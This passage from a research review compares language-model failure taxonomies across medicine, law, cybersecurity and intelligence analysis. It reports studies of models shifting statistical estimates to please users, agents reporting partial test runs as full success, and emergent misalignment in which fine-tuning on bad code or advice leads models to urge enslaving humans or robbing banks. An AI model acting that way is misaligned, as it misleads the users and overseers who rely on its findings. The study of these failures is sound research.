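| 4. Analyse alternatives | Ignores another plausible explanation | Knowledge of the subject |
| 5. Be relevant to the customer | Gives true information that is no help with the decision | Knowledge of what the customer needs |
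| 6. Argue clearly and logically | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow, or leaves out contrary evidence | The analysis and the original reports |
| 7. Explain changes of judgment | Contradicts earlier analysis without saying so | Earlier analysis |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | Gets it wrong when the evidence pointed elsewhere, or avoids a hard judgment | What was known then, and often later events |
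| 9. Use visual information where it helps | Leaves out a useful map or chart, or includes a misleading one | The analysis and its data |

A reviewer can check for most of these failures as soon as the analysis is finished. But several checks require the original reports, which are often secret, so public research is difficult.

The first standard also requires more of a model than most of the medical studies did. A faithful summary of a patient's record is usually enough. But an intelligence report may contain lies that an adversary planted, so a model can summarise it faithfully and still fail by not mentioning that possibility.

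The second standard has the most exact rules. "Unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on things like the quality of the evidence. Someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that heads has a roughly even chance. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A model that writes "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks a rule that doesn't exist in general chat. A simple program could catch that sentence, but it couldn't tell whether "likely" was the right word.

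Models can also misread words for probability, such as "unlikely", in other people's reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models turn these words into numbers much as people do, but that a model's own beliefs about a statement distorted the numbers. If a report calls a coup "unlikely" and the model already rates one as likely, the model may read the word as a higher probability than the writer intended.

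### Judging accuracy without an answer

Under the eighth standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgment possible given the information available. An analyst can therefore be wrong without having failed, and can be right by luck. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance of an invasion and so rates it "unlikely", and the invasion happens. If 30% was a sound estimate, we should expect an invasion in three out of ten such cases.

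A model's probability judgments can be checked together, but this takes many of them. If a model calls 20 events "likely" and 12 happen, the 60% rate is within the range for "likely". But if the true chance of each event was only 50%, at least 12 would still happen about a quarter of the time. Many intelligence questions also never get a clear answer, and a good warning may lead people to prevent the predicted event.

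ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A model that always answered that the situation was unclear would avoid errors, but it would be as useless as Wu and colleagues' imaginary medical adviser who recommends nothing.

### Separating facts from inferences

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what an AI tool would have to do to meet the third and fourth standards. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center. He chose these two standards because they seemed suited to a simple test, but he didn't report testing any model, so the paper doesn't show how often models fail to meet them.

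His main example is a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. If the tool writes only that the suspect drove "evasively", it has turned an interpretation into a fact. To meet the third standard, it has to:

- cite the report and mark which words come directly from it,
- list what the team saw separately from what that might mean,
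- give a source for the idea that such driving is a way of shaking off surveillance, and
- revise its conclusions if a later report shows that somebody else was driving.

To meet the fourth standard, the tool must also offer another plausible explanation, such as that the driver was lost, and say why it is less convincing.

Asgari and colleagues would probably count "evasively" as a hallucination in a clinical note, because nobody said it. But inferring that the driver may have been evading surveillance is part of an intelligence analyst's job, and the only failure is not labelling it as an inference. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, makes the same distinction in *BENGAL*, its programme on the weaknesses of language models. Teams working on hallucination in the programme have to reduce it while preserving the model's ability to draw plausible inferences.

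McMahon thought AI tools might well meet the two standards. He also worried about the analysts, citing studies in which many office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. A model can also influence an analyst early on by suggesting how to frame the question, and this may leave no trace in the finished text. McMahon proposed adding a rule to Directive 203 requiring analysts to rely on their own judgment when they use these tools. The directive still doesn't mention AI, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers readers back to Directive 203 on analytic bias.

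### Connecting the reports

Fictional cases can provide a known answer. Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, used three sets of invented reports that are often used to train analysts. Each set hides a plot among irrelevant reports, and the analyst has to work out what the plotters intend. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with and without a memory system that grouped related reports into possible storylines.

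The models summarised well but rarely went beyond what the reports stated. In one case, terrorists put a radioactive bomb on a container ship called the Holland Queen. A model's account mentioned two men with radioactive traces in their truck, a storage unit with more traces, and the ship's expected arrival in Boston. But none of the versions tested suggested that the ship might be carrying something dangerous.

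This failure is almost the opposite of hallucination, because every statement in the account could be true and well sourced, and the reader would still not get the warning.

A smaller test by Yousuf and colleagues points to a possible cause. When the researchers described two people with similar names and asked how the two might be connected, the models speculated that the names were a link. When the researchers added two more people to the description, the models stopped making the connection. This suggests that the models could speculate but missed connections when they had more material to consider.

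The models were also poor at discarding irrelevant reports. Yousuf and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which is lower when a model misses relevant reports or includes irrelevant ones. A perfect score is 1. The last column, which isn't from their paper, shows the score a program would get by marking every report as relevant, assuming they calculated F1 in the usual way.

| Case | Relevant reports | Best result with a model | Marking everything as relevant |
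|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the Crescent | 25 of 41 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Atlantic Storm | 65 of 111 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Manpad | 21 of 50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Automatic scoring of the written accounts was even less informative. BERTScore, a common measure, compares the meaning of two texts. A model's account of the Atlantic Storm case scored 0.81 against the correct solution, 0.81 against the solution to another case, Manpad, and 0.79 against random text. A test therefore needs both a known answer and a scoring method that distinguishes correct accounts from incorrect ones.

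These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, preliminary tests with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, already showed substantial improvement, and today's models are much stronger. The cases are also a limited test for newer models because every case contains a plot. This rewards a model for suspecting one, but most real collections of reports about odd behaviour probably don't contain a plot. A model that did very well on these cases might raise constant false alarms in real use.

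Newer studies cover parts of an intelligence analyst's job. *Testing Time*, by NSPDI, a national security group at the University of Virginia, tested 13 models on data that change over time and found that many struggled with the order of events. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did not test claims that draw on several documents, leaving them for later work, although combining documents is central to intelligence analysis.

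### Coming up with alternatives

The fourth standard is hard to test because several explanations may be reasonable and no answer key will contain them all. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, dealt with this by comparing answers with one another. They used software agents to remove the conclusions from research papers, accident investigations, financial analyses and similar documents, producing 988 cases in six fields, none of which is intelligence. They then asked fifteen models to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

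A judge model compared two sets of hypotheses at a time. The criteria included whether the hypotheses in each set fitted the facts, covered a wide range and differed from one another. Each pair was judged twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favour whichever answer comes first. A statistical method similar to chess ratings then turned the results into a ranking.

Hypotheses taken from the original experts' documents were also ranked anonymously and came fourth, behind those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Current models may therefore be quite good at suggesting alternatives, at least when asked. But the judge may have preferred the way models write, and the experts' hypotheses may have become less persuasive when an agent extracted them. A ranking also doesn't show whether the winner missed the most important explanation. And because the sources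 were ordinary professional documents, we can learn little from the test about how models handle evidence planted to mislead.

### Pressure to reach a conclusion

Directive 203 also requires analysts not to let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgment. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested something close to this in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, although "intelligence" in their title means ability, not spying. They made up price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. Because they had written the data, they knew that mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and had no effect in the other three.

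Fourteen models analysed the same data under three prompts. In the neutral one, the user wanted to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In the others, the user wanted to show that prices rose, or that they didn't. Allen and Peterson ran each prompt 15 or 30 times per model and measured how far the user's wish for no effect moved the result:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

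If a model estimates a rise of 2% when asked neutrally but 0.5% when the user hopes for no rise, its compliance is (2 − 0.5) / 2, or 75%. If the user's hopes didn't affect the estimate, compliance would be about zero.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt generally shifted their estimates the most towards what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all lowered their estimates sharply when the user wanted to see no effect. The pattern was similar when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops. They suggest that a capable model may be better both at seeing different ways to analyse the data and at guessing what the user wants. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

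A user who asks a model to "show" something may be asking for an argument rather than a neutral finding. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimates. Their reply is convincing for large shifts in the estimates but weaker for small ones, because defensible methods give different answers on these data. The average rise was 1.8% over the whole period after the merger but about 4.2% by the end, so a model could lower its estimate somewhat without making a mistake.

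The pressure is realistic for intelligence work, since officials often want the evidence to support a policy they favor. But the task was statistical, with a right answer and established methods, and Allen and Peterson don't claim that the result holds for unstructured judgment. An analyst weighing an informant's word against a photograph has no formula to follow, so a model doing this work might have more room to please the reader. Sycophancy in chat gives some reason to expect this, but testing it would take a separate experiment.

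The method may be more useful here than the result, because it doesn't require a known answer. Someone could give a model the same reports twice, once for an official who favours sanctions and once for one who opposes them. If the model calls an attack "likely" in one case and "unlikely" in the other, at least one judgment doesn't follow from the evidence, even if nobody knows whether an attack is coming. Meng and colleagues used the same idea when they changed irrelevant details in reports about hackers. The test can't catch a model that makes the same mistake both times.

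### Standards but no measured failure list

Nobody seems to have published a taxonomy based on observed model failures in intelligence work, though agencies may have secret ones. The nearest public effort is IARPA's two-year BENGAL programme, which began in 2026. Each team must produce a taxonomy of threats in its own area, such as hallucination or poisoned sources. When these taxonomies appear, they may be hard to combine, because IARPA's *BENGAL Presentation* (2023) specifies no shared tasks and lets each team propose its own measures.

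Research on open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information, has a similar gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Researchers had tested agents only in harmless conditions, although adversaries can be expected to plant false information. The review's taxonomy has 11 categories, which group the research by topic rather than by type of failure.

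Directive 203 could be a starting point for a list of failures, but nobody has established how to apply it to language models. A US Air Force intelligence unit poses this as an open research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

Without observed failures, we can't make most of the usual comparisons with other fields. We can't calculate what share of failures the nine standards cover, because there is no collection of failures to sort, and we can't say whether omissions are more common here than in medicine. We could match the standards with categories from other fields by their meaning, but this would compare what analysts are supposed to do with what models have been seen to do wrong. Two fields could then share a category even if models hardly ever failed that way in one of them.

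Matching also depends on how much detail we include. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides any argument into the same six parts, including the claim, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim fails. The paper applies the tool to example cases in intelligence, law and medicine, which suggests that the three fields share a basic structure. But the four experts who tried it, none of them an intelligence analyst, said that the standing of evidence also depends on factors such as its authority, age and context, so the structure needs additions for each field.

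The standards may also miss failures specific to models, because ODNI wrote them for people. They require an analyst to describe how reliable a source is, but a model may cite a source that doesn't exist. They also don't obviously cover an agent that repeats the same search until it runs out of turns. The reviewer would see only a thin report and might attribute it to a lack of evidence.

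## How much do the failure lists of different fields overlap?

Similar failures turn up in most of the five fields, often under different names. The table below matches six of these failures by meaning. The column for intelligence analysis comes from the standards in Directive 203, not from observed failures. A dash means the studies described earlier have no clear equivalent.

| Failure | General chat | Medicine | Law | Cybersecurity | Intelligence analysis | Does one definition work? |
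|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Made-up fact | Test or symptom nobody mentioned | Case that doesn't exist | Made-up technical detail | Claim that no report contains | Yes for things that don't exist, but unsupported additions need local rules |
| Misattribution | – | Real paper that doesn't support the advice | Dissent cited as the court's decision | – | Analyst's inference credited to a source | Yes, with local rules for what counts as support |
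| Omission | Missing part of the answer | Missing test or follow-up | Missing exception to a rule | Attacker profile too thin to use | Missing alternative explanation | Yes, with local rules for what the task requires |
| Outdated or inapplicable information | – | Old guideline or test result | Overruled case, or a rule for another court | Old report preferred to better new evidence | Old report treated as current | No |
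| Accepting a false premise | Going along with the user's framing | Describing a product that doesn't exist | Accepting a user's mistake about the law | – | – | Yes |
| Misplaced confidence | Wrong answer given confidently | – | Plain answer where the law is unsettled | Weak evidence treated as success | Wrong word for a likelihood | Yes, with local rules for expressing certainty |

Spotting almost any failure in law takes some knowledge of law, but a category is local only if its definition has to change too.

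Accepting a false premise is the category that needs the least adjustment from one field to another. The premise might be a made-up brand of bracket, as in the orthodontics study, or a rule, court or vote that doesn't exist, as in the legal test questions that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose. They want the model to correct the mistake and ask for the missing facts, which would be just as sensible in orthodontics. The two dashes in this row may only reflect how researchers designed their tests, since they can see this failure only if they ask a question with a false premise.

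Invention also has much the same definition in every field when the invented thing plainly doesn't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used one definition for questions about law, medical guidelines and scientific research. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, which covers both invention and misattribution. The general idea of invention still applied to programming, but the definition had to be rewritten because code rarely cites sources. The new rules covered software packages that don't exist, and functions that were made up or had made-up options.

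Two students who checked over 120 research claims agreed on about 93% of them. Fan and colleagues don't report agreement rates for law or medicine, so people may apply the definition less consistently in those fields.

Unsupported additions are harder to treat as a single category across fields, because patients may need explanations and intelligence analysts are supposed to draw inferences. Each field needs its own rule about which additions it allows.

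Even a plainly wrong detail can be hard to classify without knowledge of the field. In one case from *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave a tumour a code ending in 1 (borderline or uncertain) instead of one ending in 0 (benign). The paper classifies this as a hallucination, but someone without the coding manual couldn't tell whether the model had made up a code or picked the wrong one.

Matching "misattribution" across fields by name would cause mistakes because the word has different meanings. In cybersecurity, "attribution" means working out who carried out an attack, so a security analyst might take "misattribution" to mean blaming the wrong group. Fan and colleagues call a reference "mis-attributed" if nobody can find it, but the same reference would count as non-existent in the legal lists.

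Definitions of omission and misplaced confidence sound the same in every field, but they don't settle the difficult part of applying them. Identifying an omission depends on deciding what the task required, which doctors in Wu and colleagues' study did by rating thousands of possible actions. Misplaced confidence is more certainty than the evidence justifies, so identifying it depends on how much certainty a word expresses. Directive 203 gives numerical ranges for words such as "likely", but general chat has no such scale.

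What counts as outdated or inapplicable information depends on each field's own rules. In medicine, a new blood test usually replaces last month's, but in law an old judgment may still apply after a new one is issued. Demir and Canbaz note that earlier researchers opposed treating legal hallucinations as ordinary factual errors for a similar reason: an answer can look right and still break a rule of procedure or evidence.

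We can't use the table to judge how much the lists overlap as a whole, because its six rows are categories likely to match across fields. Rows such as "wrong court" or "wrong side of the body" would be nearly empty.

### Comparing whole lists

Cemri and colleagues made the most direct measurement of overlap. Their system, AdaMAST, turns the traces of one or more agents into a list of failure categories in four steps:

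1. A model reads a sample of traces and works out what the task is and what part each agent plays, such as solver or checker. A program also looks for signs of trouble, such as loops or cut-off output.
2. The model proposes failure categories for the system, the roles and the domain.
3. It merges duplicates and drops categories that the traces don't support.
4. Four models label new traces using the draft list. If they disagree too much, the system merges, adds or relabels categories and they try again.

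The three levels in step 2 correspond to where a fix belongs:

- System-level failures need a change to the software around the agents. An example is a final answer in the wrong format.
- Role-specific failures need a change to one agent's part. For example, a coordinator may combine conflicting answers badly.
- Domain-specific failures need more knowledge of the task. For example, a physics answer may have consistent numbers but break a physical law.

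Cemri and colleagues used this method on six kinds of task, which they call domains. The final lists varied a lot in length:

| Domain | Task | System | Role | Domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS | Competitive programming | 5 | 13 | 7 | 25 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 10 | 16 | 18 | 44 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science exam questions | 6 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| TheoremQA | Advanced mathematics | 4 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
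| DROP | Reasoning about numbers in a text | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Marketplace | Simulated trading | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The mean Jaccard overlap across the 15 pairs of domains was 0.14 for the full lists and 0.47 for the system-level categories alone. Reducing the full lists to a fixed set of broad failures, such as looping and format violations, raised the mean to 0.50.

If two equally long lists have an overlap of J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its categories with the other. An overlap of 0.14 therefore means that each list shares about a quarter of its categories, not 14%, and an overlap of 0.50 means that each shares two thirds.

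Overlap also varies widely between pairs. At the system level, the lists for DROP and Frontier-CS had nothing in common (0.00), while those for Marketplace and MMLU-Pro were identical (1.00), although trading and science exams are very different subjects. Frontier-CS was the outlier, with its five pairs averaging 0.16 and the other ten averaging 0.62. Cemri and colleagues explain that its system-level failures mostly involve tools and missing software, so the tools may matter more than the subject at this level.

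### Is 0.14 low?

Cemri and colleagues take the 0.14 as evidence that a fixed list can't replace one made for a particular system. The figure is weaker evidence about professional fields, because none of the six domains is medicine, law or intelligence analysis, and Terminal-Bench mixes security tasks with system administration and data science. Lists for professional fields could overlap less, because each field has its own sources and rules, or more, because many of the jobs involve reading documents and writing about them.

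Some of the difference also comes from how the researchers set up the agents. Of the 126 categories in the table, 31 concern roles, and these couldn't match anything in the three domains where the agents had no separate roles.

The lengths of the lists also limit the overlap. TheoremQA has 13 categories and Terminal-Bench has 44, so their overlap could be at most 13/44, or 0.30, even if every TheoremQA category also appeared in Terminal-Bench's list. With the lengths in the table, the mean across all 15 pairs could be at most 0.64.

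Cemri and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether two differently named categories were the same. In TheoremQA, the most common failure is "premature reasoning truncation", in which the agent stops before reaching a final answer. Terminal-Bench has "premature termination", in which the agent stops before finishing the task. These look like the same failure, but one is on the domain-specific list and the other is on the system-level list, so comparing names or levels would miss the match.

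The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. DROP has four system-level categories and Terminal-Bench has ten, so their overlap can't exceed 0.40, but the paper reports 0.63. All the reported system-level overlaps are consistent with shorter lists of two categories for Frontier-CS and eight for Terminal-Bench. Perhaps the researchers merged similar categories before comparing them. If so, the overlap of 0.00 between DROP and Frontier-CS is based on only two Frontier-CS categories.

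The most serious problem is that we don't know how much two lists from the same domain would overlap. Models do most of the list-making in AdaMAST, so two lists made from similar traces would probably differ somewhat. The paper doesn't report this baseline, although Cemri and colleagues could have compared the four lists they made for TheoremQA from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces. They report only the length of each list and how much it helped agents.

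They also made two lists for the same set of software bugs, one for each of two agent programs. A common failure on one list was "ad-hoc validation only". The most common failure on the other was "partial run misreported as success", in which the agent runs some of the tests and reports that everything passed. Both involve inadequate testing, but they have different names, and one is domain-specific while the other is role-specific.

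ErrorAtlas provides a rough baseline for the 0.14 overlap between the six domains. The rebuilt version of its list recovered 52% of the original categories. If the two lists were equally long, their overlap was 0.52 / (2 − 0.52), or 0.35. The methods differ, so this is only a guide, but 0.14 should probably be compared with about 0.35 rather than 1. By that comparison, the domains still differ, though much less than 0.14 alone seems to imply.

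### How grouping and labelling change the overlap

The rule for grouping failures can also change the answer. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, took 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks, each of which at least one leading model had failed, and grouped them in several ways:

| Main basis for grouping | Groups with tasks from more than one benchmark |
|---|---|
| Which models failed the task | 87% |
| Which models failed and the task's meaning, equally | 67% |
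| Mostly the task's meaning | 25% |
| Only the task's meaning | 40% |

Grouping tasks by which models fail them could suggest that failures are mostly shared between benchmarks, while grouping them by meaning could suggest the opposite. Saban prefers the first method, which put some general knowledge questions together with programming tasks. But the same models can fail two tasks for different reasons. Saban classes 836 of the tasks as universal failures, and many of these may have been grouped together only because nearly every model failed them.

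Assigning failures to an existing list involves similar choices. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of compressed models that use tools in Polish, used a program that checked each failure against a list of rules in order and applied the label of the first rule that fitted. Of the 140 failures by one model, PLLuM, 101 fitted more than one rule, and reversing the order of the rules would have changed their labels. Two fields could therefore seem to have different failures just because their lists apply the same rules in a different order.

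### Using one list in several domains

Researchers can also make one list and see whether it fits other domains, rather than making a list for each domain and comparing them. A common starting point for agents is MAST, which Cemri and several of the same colleagues also made. Its 14 categories fall into three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST's makers developed it from about 200 traces.

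*AgentRx* and MAST are both meant for agents in general, but four of the nine *AgentRx* categories have no counterpart among MAST's 14: invalid tool calls, requests that no tool supports, blocks by safety or access rules, and system faults. If each of the other five matched exactly one MAST category, the two lists would share 5 of their 18 combined categories, an overlap of 0.28.

Whether such gaps matter depends on the failures being labelled. When the *AgentRx* researchers ran their automatic labeller on 1,022 traces from the MAST project, 7.6% got a label that MAST lacks. That figure is approximate, because the labeller agreed with human annotators on the category about half to two thirds of the time. Of Li and colleagues' bug reports, 63% had no MAST counterpart.

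A list with gaps can still be useful. Cemri and colleagues tested an agent on 50 software bugs. It fixed 25 without checking its work, 30 when it checked with free-form reflection, 34 when it checked with MAST, and 35 when it checked with a list made for that agent. They ran each version once, so a difference of one bug means little. In some of their other tests, a list from the wrong domain worked about as well as one from the right domain.

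The researchers behind *AgentRx* did test their categories on new material. They developed the list from failures in online retail service, cloud computing incidents, and web and file tasks. They then froze the definitions and labelled 45 failures from other collections, which included software development and mathematics. The table shows the share of failures in each category:

| Category | Retail service | Cloud incidents | Web and file tasks | Other collections |
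|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow instructions or the plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Misread a tool's output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Invented, changed or left out information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Misunderstood the request and planned wrongly | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Lacked information from the user | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Had no tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
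| Hit a safety or access block | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| Hit a system fault | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Made an invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The shares in the last column account for 44 of the 45 failures. But the nine categories don't include an "other", and some of the added failures also came from web and file tasks, so the material wasn't entirely new. The annotators' high agreement (average kappa of 0.89) was measured only in the three original settings.

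Only three categories appear in all four columns. With about 40 failures in each column, a rare category could easily be missing by chance, but the larger differences are probably real. Missing information from the user caused a third of the failures in retail service and none in web and file tasks. Even with a shared list, different failures may be common in different fields.

One of the three categories is also so broad that it counts leaving out relevant information as a kind of invention, although most of the clinical lists separate the two. A hospital using this category couldn't tell whether its model was making up symptoms or leaving them out.

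TRAIL is a collection of 148 agent traces in which experts marked 841 errors, according to Madvil and colleagues. Cemri and colleagues used the 117 traces from general research tasks to compare a fixed list of failure categories with a derived one. Four models labelled the traces once with TRAIL's own 20 categories and once with 29 categories that AdaMAST had derived from the traces. Agreement between the models and the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's list and 0.682 with the derived one.

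This result is weak evidence about whether fixed lists transfer, because TRAIL's list was designed for this kind of trace and neither list came from another field. The kappas also measure agreement only on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors). Even with a more careful labelling procedure, agreement on the 20 detailed categories was only about 0.34.

The two lists are also more similar than the kappas suggest. 28 of the 29 derived categories fit under one of TRAIL's. For example, TRAIL's "incorrect problem identification" includes derived categories for confusing entities and for using the wrong date. The derived list seems to be mostly a more specific version of TRAIL's, and specific descriptions may have been easier for the models to apply.

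### Coverage or detail

A short list of broad categories can group together failures with many different causes. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 961 agent failures into eight broad categories and could place 956 of them (99.5%). They then had models explain each failure and group the failures by cause, which produced 505 groups. The broad category "incomplete" alone contained 264 failures from 163 of these groups.

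The label "incomplete" can cover failures that need different fixes. For example, one agent may plan a report but never start writing it, another may finish the calculations but never save the file, and a third may get an error when it tries to save the file. ErrorAtlas makes a similar trade-off, since its naming rule deliberately leaves out the details of each field.

The detailed groups have the opposite problem. Of the 505 groups, 381 contain a single failure, so they can't show what different agents have in common. Huang and colleagues also varied how strictly they separated the failures:

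| Separation | Groups | Groups found in more than one agent setup |
|---|---|---|
| No extra separation | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| Moderate | 505 | 11 (2%) |
| Strict | 665 | 0 (0%) |

The same 961 failures can seem to have a fair amount in common across agent setups (each a model together with the software that runs it), or nothing at all, depending on whether they are sorted into 23 groups or 505. The 23 groups weren't very useful, since one of them contained 650 failures. When a model sorted new failures into the groups, a second check confirmed 78% of its choices with the 23 groups and 92% with the 505. We should expect much the same trade-off when comparing fields. This study can't show it directly, because in a breakdown of 720 failures by original task, only eight came from law and two from medicine.

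Many of the detailed explanations may also describe one-off events. Huang and colleagues tested 94 of them on at least three new tasks each, which kept the suspected cause but changed details such as the subject, the data or the file format. The error never came back for 48 explanations, came back on fewer than two thirds of the tasks for 26, and came back on two thirds or more for 20. A list of every detailed explanation would therefore include many that don't help with other tasks.

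In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers about their own papers, and found 20 error patterns in seven broad categories. They suggest using the broad categories as a general guide and letting each field interpret the individual patterns.

In one example from Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a model described how engineers had tested a set of microphones but didn't mention the main test. A model developer labelled the answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". An expert in the subject also called it incomplete, and noticed a mistake in the order of events. The developer and the expert would agree on the broad category of omission, but only the expert could supply the detail. The study worked with 13 scientists and engineers, so nobody yet knows whether its seven categories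 would suit a hospital or a law firm.

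## Do similar failures in different fields have the same cause?

"Invention" is the right label when a model makes up a court case or a drug trial, whether or not the two failures have the same cause. Researchers have proposed a few causes that should operate in every field. The evidence for these causes is fairly good for some kinds of failure and nearly absent for others.

### Rewarded guessing

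The best-known proposal is that training and testing reward models for guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue for it roughly as follows:

1. A model first learns to predict text, so it learns how probable different statements are. We can use those probabilities to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting any statement the model rates above some cut-off.
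2. A model that does badly on this test will also write false statements. Its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on the test.
3. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will sometimes write a wrong one, even if its training text contained no mistakes.
4. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which beats zero.
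5. Developers choose and adjust models partly by their benchmark scores, so the guessing survives.

The second step rests on a proof that

error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where the test uses an even mix of valid statements and errors. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, which is small for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at the cut-off, and ordinary training on text keeps it small. For patternless facts, it follows that a model fresh from this first stage should get at least about as large a share wrong as the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, it should get at least about 20% wrong.

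The fourth step is easy to check. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the fifth step by having four leading models answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped the models people use.

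This argument doesn't depend on the field. The page number of a judgment and the sample size of a drug trial follow no pattern, just as birthdays don't, so we should expect models to invent both. The argument also implies that error rates will differ between kinds of fact, which fits the Japanese bar exam study, where models got precedents wrong far more often than statutes.

But this explanation mainly covers confident falsehoods. A model that leaves out a follow-up test or repeats the same command isn't guessing in this sense. Even among falsehoods, Kalai and colleagues recognise other causes, such as mistakes copied from the training text. A poor method can also produce a falsehood, even when the fact isn't rare. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while a related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and correctly found one.

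### Bad advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

Training a model to do badly in one field can make it behave badly in others, which also suggests a shared cause. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code began saying, for example, that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

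The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight sets of wrong answers led to a similar amount of malicious or illegal advice on unrelated questions, while correct answers in the same fields didn't. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

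Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and found one, which they called a "toxic persona", that became more active after training on bad answers. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the models trained on bad answers misbehave less. This is much better evidence of a shared cause than similar-looking answers would be.

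A smaller study located part of the effect more precisely. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small model on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misbehaving. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the top five heads to their original behaviour reduced the share of misaligned answers more than restoring five random ones:

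| Bad advice about | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also used example answers written by the medical copy to find the heads, which may have made the three copies look more alike than they are. Still, their result agrees with *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which reports moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on test prompts.

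Misalignment often doesn't spread, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with over 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. Training on bad advice seems to cause emergent misalignment more easily than training on bad code, which may be why Haseeb and Tahir saw it in a model with 3 billion parameters. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned.

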